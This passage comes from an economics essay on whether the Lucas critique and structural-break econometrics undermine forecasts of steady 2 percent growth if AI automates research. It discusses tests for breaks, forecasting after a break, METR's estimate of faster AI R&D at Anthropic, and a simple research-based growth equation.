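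They ran 20,000 simulations, each with 82 quarters in which the central bank responds weakly to inflation and 61 in which it responds strongly. The table compares their detection rates with Rudebusch's. It omits his version without expectations, in which the coefficients do not change.

| Simulated change of policy | Chow test | Detects break in output equation | Detects break in inflation equation |
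|---|---|---|---|
| Rudebusch, three pairs of rules | Ordinary | 6–16% | 4–13% |
| Lubik and Surico, weak to strong response | Ordinary | 3% | 9% |
| Lubik and Surico, weak to strong response | Corrected | 17% | 45% |
| The same, with 150 quarters in each period | Corrected | 12% | 78% |
| Lubik and Surico, strong to stronger response | Corrected | 16% | 23% |

Much of the disagreement concerns how weak policy was in the 1970s. If a central bank raises interest rates by less than inflation rises, the real cost of borrowing falls, which can push inflation up further. Rudebusch's method could not handle such a rule, so in two of his three pairs of policy rules he raised the early response of interest rates to inflation to 1.1, and raised the later response in proportion. Lubik and Surico kept a weak early response of 0.4. In their model, this leaves many paths of inflation consistent with people's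 expectations, and inflation persists for longer. Their measure of persistence falls from 0.69 to 0.29 when policy changes, a far larger shift than any in Rudebusch's simulations. When they kept both policies strong and raised the response from 1.5 to 2.5, even the corrected test usually missed the break.

They also tested US data from 1960 to 2005. The ordinary Chow test found no break in the equations for output and inflation, but a test that allows the size of the errors to change found one in each. They dated the breaks to 1983 for output and 1981 for inflation, soon after a break in the interest rate equation in 1980. The timing fits the critique, although other changes in the early 1980s could also have shifted the coefficients. A rival explanation is that the economy suffered smaller shocks. However, inflation also became less persistent in the data. In their model, smaller shocks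 make output and inflation less volatile but don't make inflation less persistent, while the change of policy does both.

Even the corrected test missed the break in the inflation equation more than half the time in samples of realistic length, so an equation that passes the test may still have changed. Rudebusch's comparison of average coefficients is therefore a stronger reason than the test results to think that fitted equations can still hold after a policy change. He limits this conclusion to changes like those in his data and warns that the same equations may be unsuitable for policies outside historical experience.

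### When past responses are enough

Economists have also tried to specify when they can rely on fitted equations despite the critique. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, point out that people have to infer a central bank's policy rule from what the bank does. A small departure from the usual pattern looks like ordinary variation, so people have no reason to change their expectations.

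Leeper and Zha separate two effects of a policy action. The direct effect is what happens if people still believe the current policy rule is in force, and a fitted model can estimate it. The model leaves out the expectations effect, which comes from people changing their beliefs about the rule. Leeper and Zha call an action modest if its direct effect is well within two standard deviations of the usual effects of policy surprises over the same horizon.

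They illustrate this with a simulated economy in which the money supply grows by about 3 percent a year under one rule and 13 percent under the other. People start out 98 percent sure that the low-growth rule is in force. In one experiment, the central bank adds a surprise of two thirds of a standard deviation to money growth every month for four years, and people's confidence in the low-growth rule gradually falls to 4 percent. By the end, their changed expectations have lowered output by nearly 4 percent, cancelling the direct boost that a fitted model would still predict.

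In another experiment, the bank adds the same total in four months, with surprises of eight standard deviations, and then stops. People quickly decide that the rule has changed, but return to their old belief when the surprises end. After four years, the expectations effect on output is 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 3.5 in the first experiment. A fitted model can therefore be less reliable after a small, lasting change than after a large, brief one.

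Expectations matter less when the possible rules are similar. Leeper and Zha chose growth rates of 6.4 and 9.4 percent to resemble US experience, and with these rates the four-year experiment hardly changes people's beliefs. The expectations effect on output is 0.06 standard deviations, but the direct effect still exceeds the limit for a modest action. An action that fails the criterion may therefore be harmless, so it is best to treat failure as a warning.

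To use Leeper and Zha's criterion for a modest policy action, economists need a model fitted to a period with a single policy rule, and a way to separate policy surprises from the central bank's normal responses to the economy. They also have to assume that people firmly believe the rule will continue. Leeper and Zha conclude from US data for 1959 to 1998 that many of the actions the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest, and that a fitted model can forecast their effects reliably. The criterion excludes lasting changes to the policy rule.

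Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, show that economists can sometimes also forecast the effects of a new rule. In their models, households and firms respond to current and expected future policy settings, but not to the rule that produces them. If people expect the same interest rates for the next five years, they behave the same way whether those rates follow from a new rule or from a series of announced departures from the old one. Economists can then combine the estimated effects of past departures to forecast the new rule's effects.

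Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unexpected one-point rise in this year's interest rate lowers inflation by 0.2 percentage points this year and 0.4 next year. Announcing today that the rate will rise by one point next year lowers inflation by 0.1 points this year and 0.3 next year. After an oil shock, a proposed new rule would set the rate 2 points higher this year and 1 point higher next year than the old rule would. Adding twice the first response to the second shows that inflation would be 0.5 points lower this year and 1.1 points lower next year. This calculation accounts for expectations because the announcement's effects include people's reactions to a future rise. An economist who used only the effects of unexpected rises would make the error that Lucas described.

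The method requires some assumptions about the structure of the economy, but not a complete structural model. The economy has to be close to linear, so that doubling a policy change doubles its effects and the effects of separate changes add up. Policy must also affect people only through its expected path. Lucas's model of the Phillips curve doesn't meet this second condition, because how strongly sellers respond to prices depends on how erratic policy is.

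The data requirement is harder to meet. To evaluate a new rule exactly, economists need to know how the economy responds to a separate announcement for each future date when the rule would change policy. But they have credible estimates for only a few kinds of policy surprise, so they have to approximate the rule with those. For example, they could forecast the effect of a temporary investment tax credit from responses to earlier credits if firms had known when those would end, but they could not do this for a country that has never offered one.

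## Whether the critique covers a change in technology

Lucas wrote about changes in government policy, whereas automated research would be a change in technology. His argument covers how people and governments might react to automated research. Only Haavelmo's broader argument about autonomy covers the change in research itself.

### Lucas's footnote on technology

In footnote 9 of his paper, Lucas separates drift caused by new technology from drift caused by people's changing expectations. He writes that when new technology shifts a production function, a random walk probably describes the shifts well. Cooley and Prescott proposed this pattern for coefficients, with each change independent of earlier ones.

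On Lucas's account, changes in technology can therefore also make a fitted equation fail, but they lack the systematic direction that he found in people's responses to policy. Economists can predict from theory which way a permanent tax cut will move household spending, but not which way a random walk will go.

A random walk suits the many small, unrelated improvements of ordinary years. Suppose TFP grows by 1 percent a year on average, and random shifts typically push it 1.5 percent up or down each year. Because the shifts partly cancel, TFP will typically be about 7.5 percent away from its trend after 25 years. If automated research raised TFP growth to 3 percent over the same period, TFP would end up 63 percent above the trend. This random walk would almost never produce so large a gap, so a forecaster who relied on it would in effect be ruling out automated research.

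Lucas's reasoning about expectations extends beyond policy. In his general model, outside forces drive the economy, and the government controls only some of them. People base their decisions on forecasts of whichever forces matter to them. A household that knows a $1,000 raise is permanent will spend most of it, whether the money comes from the government or an employer. If AI changes how wages or profits behave, and people know it, they will change their forecasts and therefore their decisions, so the coefficients estimated from past data will change too.

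Haavelmo's argument applies even when expectations play no role. The wheat farmers' new machines changed the whole reduced form even though buyers behaved as before. So someone who rejects a fitted growth trend because machines will do the research is making Haavelmo's argument, even if they call it the Lucas critique.

### Expectations, laboratories and governments

People may change their behaviour before automated research arrives. Suppose a household spends 90 percent of its permanent income and values each future dollar 5 percent less for every year it has to wait. It becomes convinced that AI will raise its income by $10,000 a year, permanently, starting in ten years. Its permanent income immediately rises by 0.95¹⁰ × $10,000, or about $6,000, and its spending rises by about $5,400. An equation fitted to past income and spending predicts no increase, because the household's current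 income has not changed. If many households spend more in this way, national saving falls and leaves less for investment. A household that expects AI to eliminate its job would save more.

Firms also invest in AI before the productivity gains arrive. According to a commentary on the New Zealand site interest.co.nz, widespread gains are likely to come years after the current spending. An equation that predicts investment from current sales would miss this spending.

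AI may also change the number of future researchers by changing which careers students choose. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported in August 2026 that an employment gap for young workers in jobs exposed to AI had widened to 19 percent. Students who hear about this gap may train for other work, though the figure does not measure their plans.

Lucas's argument covers all these reactions, but they are hard to model. Lucas relies on rational expectations, John Muth's assumption that the probabilities people act on match the true ones. This is plausible for a household that has watched its own income for decades. But no one has seen an economy with automated research, and no government can announce in advance how one will behave, so a modeller who accepts Lucas's argument still has to guess what people believe.

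A fitted relationship can also fail when no one anticipates the change. In *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Charles Jones describes a growth problem that took him a couple of hours at the whiteboard. OpenAI's o1 Pro model solved it correctly in five minutes. He says that he was somewhat lucky the first time and that the model makes mistakes, but he now uses it constantly.

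Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, including 20 hours of algebra that a machine can now do almost instantly. A researcher now finishes a project every 80 hours and so completes 25 percent more of them. New ideas then arrive 25 percent faster than an equation based on the number of researchers would predict. Haavelmo's argument explains this error and Lucas's does not, because the equation for producing ideas has changed without anyone needing to change their expectations.

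The economist Benjamin Jones argues in a talk called *AI in Research & Development* that speeding up research could become AI's most important economic effect. If AI makes shoe factories 10 percent more productive, they make 10 percent more shoes with the same inputs, which is a one-time gain. If AI speeds up research enough to raise economic growth from 2 to 2.2 percent a year, and the faster growth lasts, income will be 10 percent higher after 50 years than it would otherwise have been, and 22 percent higher after a century.

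Governments may respond to AI with new rules. Economists, including sixteen Nobel laureates, called on them in July 2026 to prepare, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Suppose a government announces a tax on new data centres starting in 2030. Firms that believe the announcement will rush to build in 2029 and build less in 2030. An investment equation fitted to years without the tax would not predict either change. Lucas wrote about this kind of case, and the size of the error depends on what firms expect, as it did with the investment tax credit.

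Some rules would have an effect even if nobody expected them. A law requiring a human scientist to approve every experiment would slow automated laboratories directly. Lucas's argument would cover only people's reactions to the law, while Haavelmo's would also cover its effect on the laboratories.

### A trend that outlasted electricity and the computer

Defenders of the fitted trend can accept this and still point to its record. The 2 percent trend goes back to 1870, shortly before Thomas Edison began experimenting with electric lighting. In a Summer 2026 *Journal of Economic Perspectives* article, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Charles Jones lists the inventions that followed, including the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Many were general-purpose technologies, whose effects spread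 through the whole economy, yet he writes that none of them appears to have changed the long-run growth rate.

One of Jones's explanations is that new ideas are getting harder to find, so the economy needs the next big invention just to keep growing at 2 percent. Growth would have slowed if electricity had been the last such invention. AI may likewise keep growth at that rate for another 50 years without raising it. If so, the 2 percent figure already includes the effect of major new technologies, and a forecaster who adds a boost for AI would count part of that effect twice.

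In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, Wynne and Derr (2025), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, extend the past trend of 1.9 percent annual growth to 2050, which would make income per person 63 percent higher than in 2024. In the scenario they find more reasonable than extreme ones, AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade. They calculate that this would raise income per person in 2050 by only a few thousand dollars, or about 3 percent.

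The boost of 0.3 points is at the bottom of a range that Wynne and Derr take from economists at Goldman Sachs. The middle estimate, 1.5 points for a decade, would leave income per person about 16 percent above the trend, and the top estimate, 3 points, would leave it about 34 percent above.

Wynne and Derr's chart also includes two hypothetical lines for a technological singularity, in which AI surpasses human intelligence. In one, machines end scarcity, and in the other, humanity dies out. They see little evidence for giving either much weight. They also discuss whether AI could speed up discovery, and mention the AI model for predicting protein structures that earned its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. But their projection is a fitted trend with an outside estimate added. It has no equation for research, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of faster discovery.

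The trend's long record is evidence that something has kept growth near 2 percent. If the growth rate had followed a random walk with yearly steps of about 0.1 percentage points, it would typically have ended up about 1.2 points from where it started after 150 years.

But the record contains only a few tests of what a major technology does to growth. Suppose we start with no opinion about how often such technologies change the long-run growth rate, and then observe four that do not. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, still gives a one-in-six chance that the fifth will. This estimate also assumes that AI is comparable to the other four.

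Growth can also speed up temporarily while its long-run average stays nearly the same. Syverson (2026) writes that past general-purpose technologies sped up productivity growth, and Wynne and Derr attribute part of the boom that began in the mid-1990s to information technology. If growth is 3 percent instead of 2 percent for one decade, income is about 10 percent higher at the end, but the average over 150 years rises by only about 0.07 percentage points. The long-run trend is therefore weaker evidence about growth in the 2030s than about growth over the next century.

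### People still did the research

The usual explanation for steady growth in idea-based models is that rising research effort offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Critics of the trend can reply that the extra effort came from people. A population that grows by 0.3 percent a year takes about 230 years to double.

If machines can do research, a richer economy can buy more of them. Jones describes a possible feedback loop in which AI that writes most software also looks for better algorithms and chip designs, making AI cheaper and more capable. He thinks there could eventually be billions of virtual research assistants. Electricity also helped people invent things, but it could not do the research itself.

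*The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes innovations by how long they raise productivity growth. For some, the effect fades once everyone who wants the innovation has it. The effect lasts much longer for general-purpose technologies and for "inventions in the method of invention", which change how people make discoveries. AI that does research would belong to the last group.

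But the microscope belongs there too, so defenders of the trend can answer that the automation of research is also old. Jones points out, in the passage that Conversable Economist quotes, that many earlier inventions automated some of the work of creating ideas by improving scientific tools. Observatories once employed people to do calculations that a laptop now does in an instant. Growth stayed near 2 percent while this happened.

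Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 percent of the tasks across US private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. They calculate that at least 87 percent of TFP growth since 1950 would have disappeared if machines had taken over no further tasks after that year, so the trend seems to have depended on continued automation.

These estimates are rough. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to identify which tasks firms had automated and when, which they call a "heroic measurement". The share of lost growth falls to 57 percent if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.1 instead of 0.3. The figures also describe businesses in general. Jones and Tonetti assume the same automation applies to research, so the estimates are not direct evidence of how much scientific work machines have taken over.

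### The last hours of human work

Charles Jones's lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), note that a simple model of automation predicts rising growth, which is hard to reconcile with the 20th century, when automation continued but growth did not speed up. The example of the research project that takes 100 hours suggests one way to reconcile the model with this history.

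If machines take over 50 of the 100 hours and do that work almost instantly, each researcher completes twice as many projects. If this happens gradually over a century, it adds only about 0.7 percent a year to the number of completed projects, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas could easily cancel that out. If machines take over 99 hours, each researcher completes 100 times as many projects as at the start. Once they take over the last hour, the supply of researchers no longer limits the number of projects.

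Machines would still face limits, since they need computing power and a clinical trial takes time no matter who designs it. But the example shows that growth can be steady during partial automation and still become much faster once automation is nearly complete.

The dispute therefore depends on whether people will remain necessary for some essential part of research over the forecast period. If so, AI may be like the computer, and the trend's record is good evidence. Otherwise, none of the earlier technologies is a close precedent.

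Economists make different assumptions about this. *AI in Science* (2026) models AI as a tool that helps researchers search possible combinations, and treats human judgment as indispensable for tasks such as finding the best explanation of a surprising result, especially when data are scarce. This is a premise of the model, so we cannot use its conclusions to determine whether the premise will still hold as AI improves.

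Charles Jones is less sure that people will keep such a role. In his San Francisco talk, he wonders whether AI could do everything he does as a researcher in two, five or ten years. Although he has spent much of his career studying the 2 percent trend, he expects AI to change things profoundly over the next 25 years and calls continued 2 percent growth the worst case. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones assumes.

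Jones and Tonetti simulate both possibilities in the March 2026 version of their paper. If machines keep improving at the pace of private business as a whole, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, annual growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

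In the slower simulation, growth explodes if machines eventually take over every task, but eventually falls to a low rate if people always keep 3 percent of them. The two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so a forecaster could not tell which one the economy was on even after several more decades of steady growth.

Evidence about research itself may be more informative. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) shows that AI's effect in any field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the remaining bottlenecks. He proposes linking AI benchmarks to these quantities field by field, because AI may remove the main bottleneck in software design while cancer researchers still wait for results from patients.

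## What a structural break does to a fitted trend

If automated research changes how fast the economy grows, the growth figures will contain a structural break, a lasting shift in the parameters of a statistical relationship. The kind and size of the break determine how badly it damages a forecast and how soon anyone can see it in the data.

### Breaks in level, growth and volatility

Suppose income per person has grown by 2 percent a year for decades. A war then cuts it by 5 percent, and growth resumes at 2 percent a year. This is a break in level. Income stays 5 percent below the old trend line, but a forecaster can redraw the line from the new starting point and keep extending it.

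If growth instead rises from 2 to 3 percent a year, the break is in the growth rate and the forecaster's error compounds. Income is about 1 percent above the old trend after a year and 28 percent above it after 25.

A break in volatility changes the usual size of growth's ups and downs but not its average. US output growth became steadier in the 1980s, a change economists call the Great Moderation. After such a break, a fitted trend still gives the right central forecast, but the range around it is wrong. If the ups and downs halve in size, a range based on the old data is twice as wide as it should be.

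In annual growth figures, a break in level shows up as one unusual year, while a break in the growth rate shows up as a lasting change in the average. A forecaster who has seen only one unusual year can't tell which kind of break occurred.

### Testing for a break

The simplest test applies when an economist has a date in mind for some outside reason, such as a new law. The economist compares average growth before and after that date, and divides the difference by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance:

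t = (average after − average before) / (σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of growth, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of periods before and after the date. By chance alone, t would be above about 2 or below about −2 only about 5 percent of the time. The Chow test extends the same comparison to equations with several coefficients.

A break can matter a great deal to an economy and still be small relative to the quarterly variation in growth. Baek (2020) notes in *Estimation of a Structural Break Point in Linear Regression Models* that US real GDP grew by an average of 0.68 percent a quarter from 1970 to mid-2018, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. A fall of 0.25 points in average quarterly growth would take a percentage point off annual growth, yet it is less than a third of a standard deviation.

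One of Baek's simulations resembles this record, with 100 quarters and average growth that falls from 0.88 to 0.59 percent after the 30th. The standard error of the difference is 0.17 points, so the t-statistic is typically about 1.7 in absolute value. Even an economist who knew the exact date of the break would therefore detect it in fewer than two out of five such histories.

Without a date in mind, the economist has to calculate t for every plausible date and take the largest. This makes false alarms more likely. Twenty unrelated tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, would produce at least one false alarm 64 percent of the time. Tests of neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the problem is less severe, but the threshold for t still has to rise. The econometrician Donald Andrews showed in 1993 that the threshold for a shift in an average should be about 3 standard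 errors instead of 2.

The best-known candidate for a structural break in postwar US data is the slowdown around 1973. In a 1989 study of economic trends, Pierre Perron treated the 1973 oil-price shock as a break with a known date. Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews objected in 1992 that economists had chosen 1973 after seeing the data, and that a test should allow for this. Economists who look for AI's effect on growth will face the same objection, since AI has no obvious starting date and they could try several.

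Estimating the date of the break is harder still. The usual method, least squares, tries each date, fits one average before it and another after it, and keeps the date that gives the smallest sum of squared errors. Baek shows that when the break is small, this method often picks a date near the beginning or end of the sample, wherever the true break lies. A date near either end leaves only a few quarters on one side, and their average can differ greatly from the rest by chance.

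Baek's remedy is to multiply the score for each date by a weight, √(ρ(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the fraction of the sample that comes before the date. The weight is 0.5 in the middle of the sample and about 0.1 when only 1 percent of the data lies on one side. Applied to postwar US growth, the weighted method puts the break in the early 1970s whichever sample period Baek uses. Least squares puts it in the 1970s for some periods, but in 1952 or 2000 for others. The weights build in the assumption that breaks near the ends of the sample are unlikely, which makes the method a poor choice for detecting a very recent break.

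### Why forecasts fail after a break

The econometrician David Hendry, working first with Michael Clements and later with Grayham Mizon, found that forecasts go wrong repeatedly in the same direction mainly when the long-run average of the thing being forecast shifts. A fitted trend leaves out most of what drives growth, which makes its forecasts less precise. But as long as the averages and effects of the omitted variables stay the same, the errors are as likely to be positive as negative.

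Hendry and Mizon (2012), in *Forecasting from Structural Econometric Models*, demonstrate this with a simulated economy in which each period's outcome x depends on the one before:

x = μ + ρ × (previous x) + random variation

The long-run average of x is μ / (1 − ρ). With μ at 10 and ρ at 0.8, the average is 50. ρ then falls to 0.4, which lowers the average to about 17. The forecaster knows the original equation exactly but does not know that it has changed.

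The table shows this example without the random variation. It also shows a second forecast, which adds 0.8 times the latest change to the latest outcome.

| Periods after the break | Outcome | Forecast from the original equation | Forecast from the latest outcome and change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 22.0 | 34.0 | 14.0 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 27.6 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 25.0 | 16.2 |

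The original equation keeps predicting a recovery towards 50 while x continues to fall. Its error shrinks to about 7 and then stays there for as long as the forecaster uses the equation. A growth model with a built-in long-run rate of 2 percent has the same weakness. If the true rate becomes 4 percent, the model will keep predicting a return to 2 percent.

An equation can describe the causes of past growth correctly and still forecast badly after a break. In another version, Hendry and Mizon add an outside cause of x, include it correctly in the forecasting equation and give the forecaster its future values. When ρ falls, the forecasts still fail almost exactly as before.

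A wrong model can also forecast well after a break. In a third version, Hendry and Mizon omit the outside cause from the forecasting equation, raise μ from 10 to 50 and cut ρ from 0.8 to 0.4. The changes offset each other, so the long-run average stays at 100 and the forecasts barely worsen. They conclude that neither success nor failure at forecasting is a reliable guide to whether a model is true.

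The forecast in the last column of the table is much more accurate from the second period on. In Hendry and Mizon's simulation with random variation, this kind of adjustment reduced the typical error over the last nine of ten forecasts from 3.8 to 2.0. It also roughly halved the errors in their forecasts of British GDP growth over the first five quarters of the 2008 recession. When there is no break, the adjustment makes forecasts slightly worse, with a typical error of 1.0 instead of 0.87, because it reacts to random variation.

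But the adjusted forecast misses the first period by the same 20 as the original equation, because the adjustment relies on past errors. A forecaster who revises every quarter can recover quickly from a break, but someone publishing a forecast for 2045 today can't use errors that haven't happened yet. A structural model lets the forecaster enter a rise in research effort before it happens, but as Hendry and Mizon point out, a variable that explains past shifts improves forecasts only if the forecaster can also predict it.

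They add that many combinations of changes in μ, ρ and the effect of outside causes can produce nearly the same path for x. If growth did speed up, it would take a long time to tell from the growth figures alone whether machines had become better researchers, ideas had become easier to find or firms had invested more.

### How long a break takes to show

Suppose annual growth varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, which is roughly right for the United States since 1970. The average of n years then has a standard error of 2/√n points. For a shift in growth to stand two standard errors clear of the old average, it has to equal 4/√n, which gives

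years needed = (4 / shift)²

A 1-point rise in growth takes 16 years to detect, a 2-point rise takes four, and a half-point rise takes 64. The 0.1 points a year that CBO expects from AI would take 1,600 years. A 10-point rise would be five standard deviations above the old average, so it would show in the first annual figure, but the forecaster would need another year or two to tell faster growth from a one-time jump.

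These figures are optimistic for small shifts. They assume that the forecaster knows the old average exactly and that one year's luck does not carry over into the next. If the old average comes from only 50 years of data, detecting a 1-point rise takes about 24 years. Even then the forecaster has only an even chance of detecting it, because the measured rise will fall below the threshold half the time. With the old average known, an 80 percent chance of detection takes about 32 years. If the forecaster also has to search for the date of the break, and so uses a threshold of 3 standard errors, an even chance takes 36 years.

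In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the economists' median forecast under rapid AI progress put growth in the late 2040s only about 1 percentage point above its recent rate. If they are right, AI could surpass people at most tasks by 2030 and GDP figures might still not clearly show a break until well into the 2040s. Steady growth over the next few years would be strong evidence against forecasts of explosive growth in those years, but almost no evidence against a 1-point rise by the late 2040s.

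### Which trend?

A break is a departure from a trend, so whether one exists also depends on which trend the forecaster fitted. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, US income per person grew by about 2.5 percent a year from 1950 to 1973 and 2 percent from 1973 to 1998. A forecaster who extended the 1950–1973 trend would have overestimated income in 1998 by about 12 percent. If the trend had started in 1870 instead, the postwar boom would have looked like a temporary departure, and the later slowdown like a return to normal growth.

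Choosing a curve matters more than choosing a starting date. Constant percentage growth fits US income per person over 150 years, but it cannot describe all of human history. At 2 percent a year, an economy grows by a factor of nearly 400 million in a thousand years, and for most of the past 10,000 years growth was far slower than that.

*Modeling the human trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) fits a curve to world output over this much longer period. On this curve, the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. For example, if the growth rate were proportional to the square root of output, an economy would grow twice as fast once it had quadrupled. Each doubling then takes less time than the last, and output reaches infinity on a definite date. Roodman adds random variation to the model, which makes the date uncertain, but the model still implies that output eventually becomes infinite. No economy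 can produce infinite output, so the curve must stop fitting at some point before then.

The square-root rule already fits recent decades poorly. World output grew by about 5 percent a year in the 1960s. By the 2010s the world economy was more than four times as large, so under the rule it should have grown by over 10 percent a year. It grew by about 3 percent. Forecasters can take this as a break in an accelerating trend or as proof that the trend was never the right one.

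The usual explanation for the slowdown is a change in behaviour. For most of history, extra output supported a larger population, and more people had more ideas. Once richer families began having fewer children, extra output no longer produced many extra researchers. Machines that do research could restore that link, so someone who accepts this explanation has a reason to take the older acceleration seriously, regardless of how well the curve fits.

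In *Additive Growth* (2022), the economist Thomas Philippon finds that total factor productivity tends to rise by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage, so percentage growth declines as productivity rises. For example, if productivity starts at 100 and rises by 2 each year, growth is 2 percent at first and 1 percent once productivity reaches 200. On rare occasions the yearly amount jumps, as Philippon finds it did in the United States around the 1930s.

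With a linear trend, percentage growth falls over time even without a break, which explains some of the slowdown since the early 1970s. Steady percentage growth over the long run requires a series of breaks, each to a steeper line. A forecaster who adopts Philippon's curve would treat AI as a candidate for the next break, and would expect percentage growth to decline if none came.

The next table shows the three shapes for an imaginary economy that starts at 1 and grows by 2 percent in the first year. The accelerating curve uses the square-root rule.

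| Years ahead | Constant amount | Constant percentage | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 25 | 1.50 | 1.64 | 1.78 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 2.69 | 4.00 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 7.24 | Infinite |

After ten years the three curves differ by less than 3 percent, about as much as a single recession can reduce output. It may take decades for the data to clearly favour one curve, and a forecaster who chose the wrong one at the start may publish bad forecasts until then.

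### A faster pace at one AI company

A moderate break would show up slowly in GDP, so forecasters also look for one in the pace of AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining whether AI had sped up research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Such tasks have answers that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that, by this measure, the company made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before October 2025.

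*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes an estimate from a fitted trend with a break in its slope. Anthropic's index of its models' benchmark scores has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

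The choice of data also affects what kind of break appears. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue for a single jump at the Mythos model, with the same pace before and after. That would be a break in level. Adding unreleased models makes it look like a break in the growth rate.

METR also guesses that AI's help accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, and that other factors played a larger part in late 2025. A fitted line can show that the pace changed, but not how much of the change is due to AI. That share depends on how fast Anthropic would have improved its models without AI's help, which nobody observed. METR used internal data to rule out one other explanation, faster growth in the computing power used to train models. To divide the acceleration among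 the remaining causes, an analyst needs an equation for how research produces better models.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) roughly estimates how much researchers' effective work must have risen if faster software progress alone doubled the overall pace of AI progress. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Because training compute also contributes to AI progress, software progress must have more than doubled in speed. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the overall speed-up and AI's share of it. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If their work and this experimental computing matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of each, so researchers' effective work must have risen four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to perhaps tenfold because good ideas become harder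 to find as research speeds up. Anthropic staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

That calculation credits AI with the whole software speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a similar equation:

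software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose software progress has doubled. The benchmark trend would be the same in each of three cases. If research compute has followed its old path, labour must have risen about 3.5-fold, and the whole speed-up is due to AI. If research compute has doubled relative to that path, labour need only have doubled, and it accounts for 55 percent of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. If research compute has tripled, labour need only have risen about 1.4-fold, and its share falls below 30 percent.

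Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50 percent. Part of the disagreement may be about what to count. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers faster, AI was also an indirect cause of the progress that came from that computing power. The distinction still matters to a forecaster because computing power costs money and takes time to build, and progress that depends on it could slow if the supply grew more slowly.

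The public cannot check METR's figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the material METR saw but could not describe, and both bear directly on AI's share. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers might have disputed the 80 percent even if all of it had been published.

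## A worked example: automated research in a simple growth model

To estimate how much automated research would speed up growth, we need an equation for how research raises productivity. Growth economists have a standard one that is simple enough to solve by hand. In the example below, it predicts that productivity reaches 2.52 times its starting level after ten years of automated research, while extrapolating the old trend gives 1.22 times. The inputs are invented round numbers, so the example illustrates the method and is not a forecast.

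### The research equation

The equation is

g = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

where g is the growth rate of productivity, A is its level, S is research effort and θ is a constant that sets the scale.

The research exponent, λ, measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles growth. If λ is 0.3, doubling effort raises growth by only 23 percent, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The difficulty exponent, β, measures how fast growth becomes harder to sustain as productivity rises. If β is 2 and productivity has doubled, the same effort produces only a quarter as much growth.

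In *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (1995) proposed the equation because earlier models did not fit the data. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, λ is 1 and β is 0, so growth is proportional to research effort. If effort rises by 4 percent a year, a growth rate of 2 percent climbs to 14 percent within 50 years. Industrialised countries greatly expanded their research, but their growth rates showed no such increase.

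The computer chip industry is a clear example. Jones (2021) notes in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that the number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35 percent a year for about 50 years, while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. Research effort had to grow by about 6 percent a year to keep the growth rate of transistors from falling.

The equation uses total research effort rather than effort per worker because any number of people can use the same idea at once. Jones points out that a million workers need a million computers, but the spreadsheet program they all use has to be written only once.

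### Where the 2 percent comes from

Suppose research effort grows at a steady rate n. Then S^λ grows at λn, A^(−β) shrinks at βg, and θ stays the same. The growth rate of productivity therefore changes at the rate

growth of g = λn − βg

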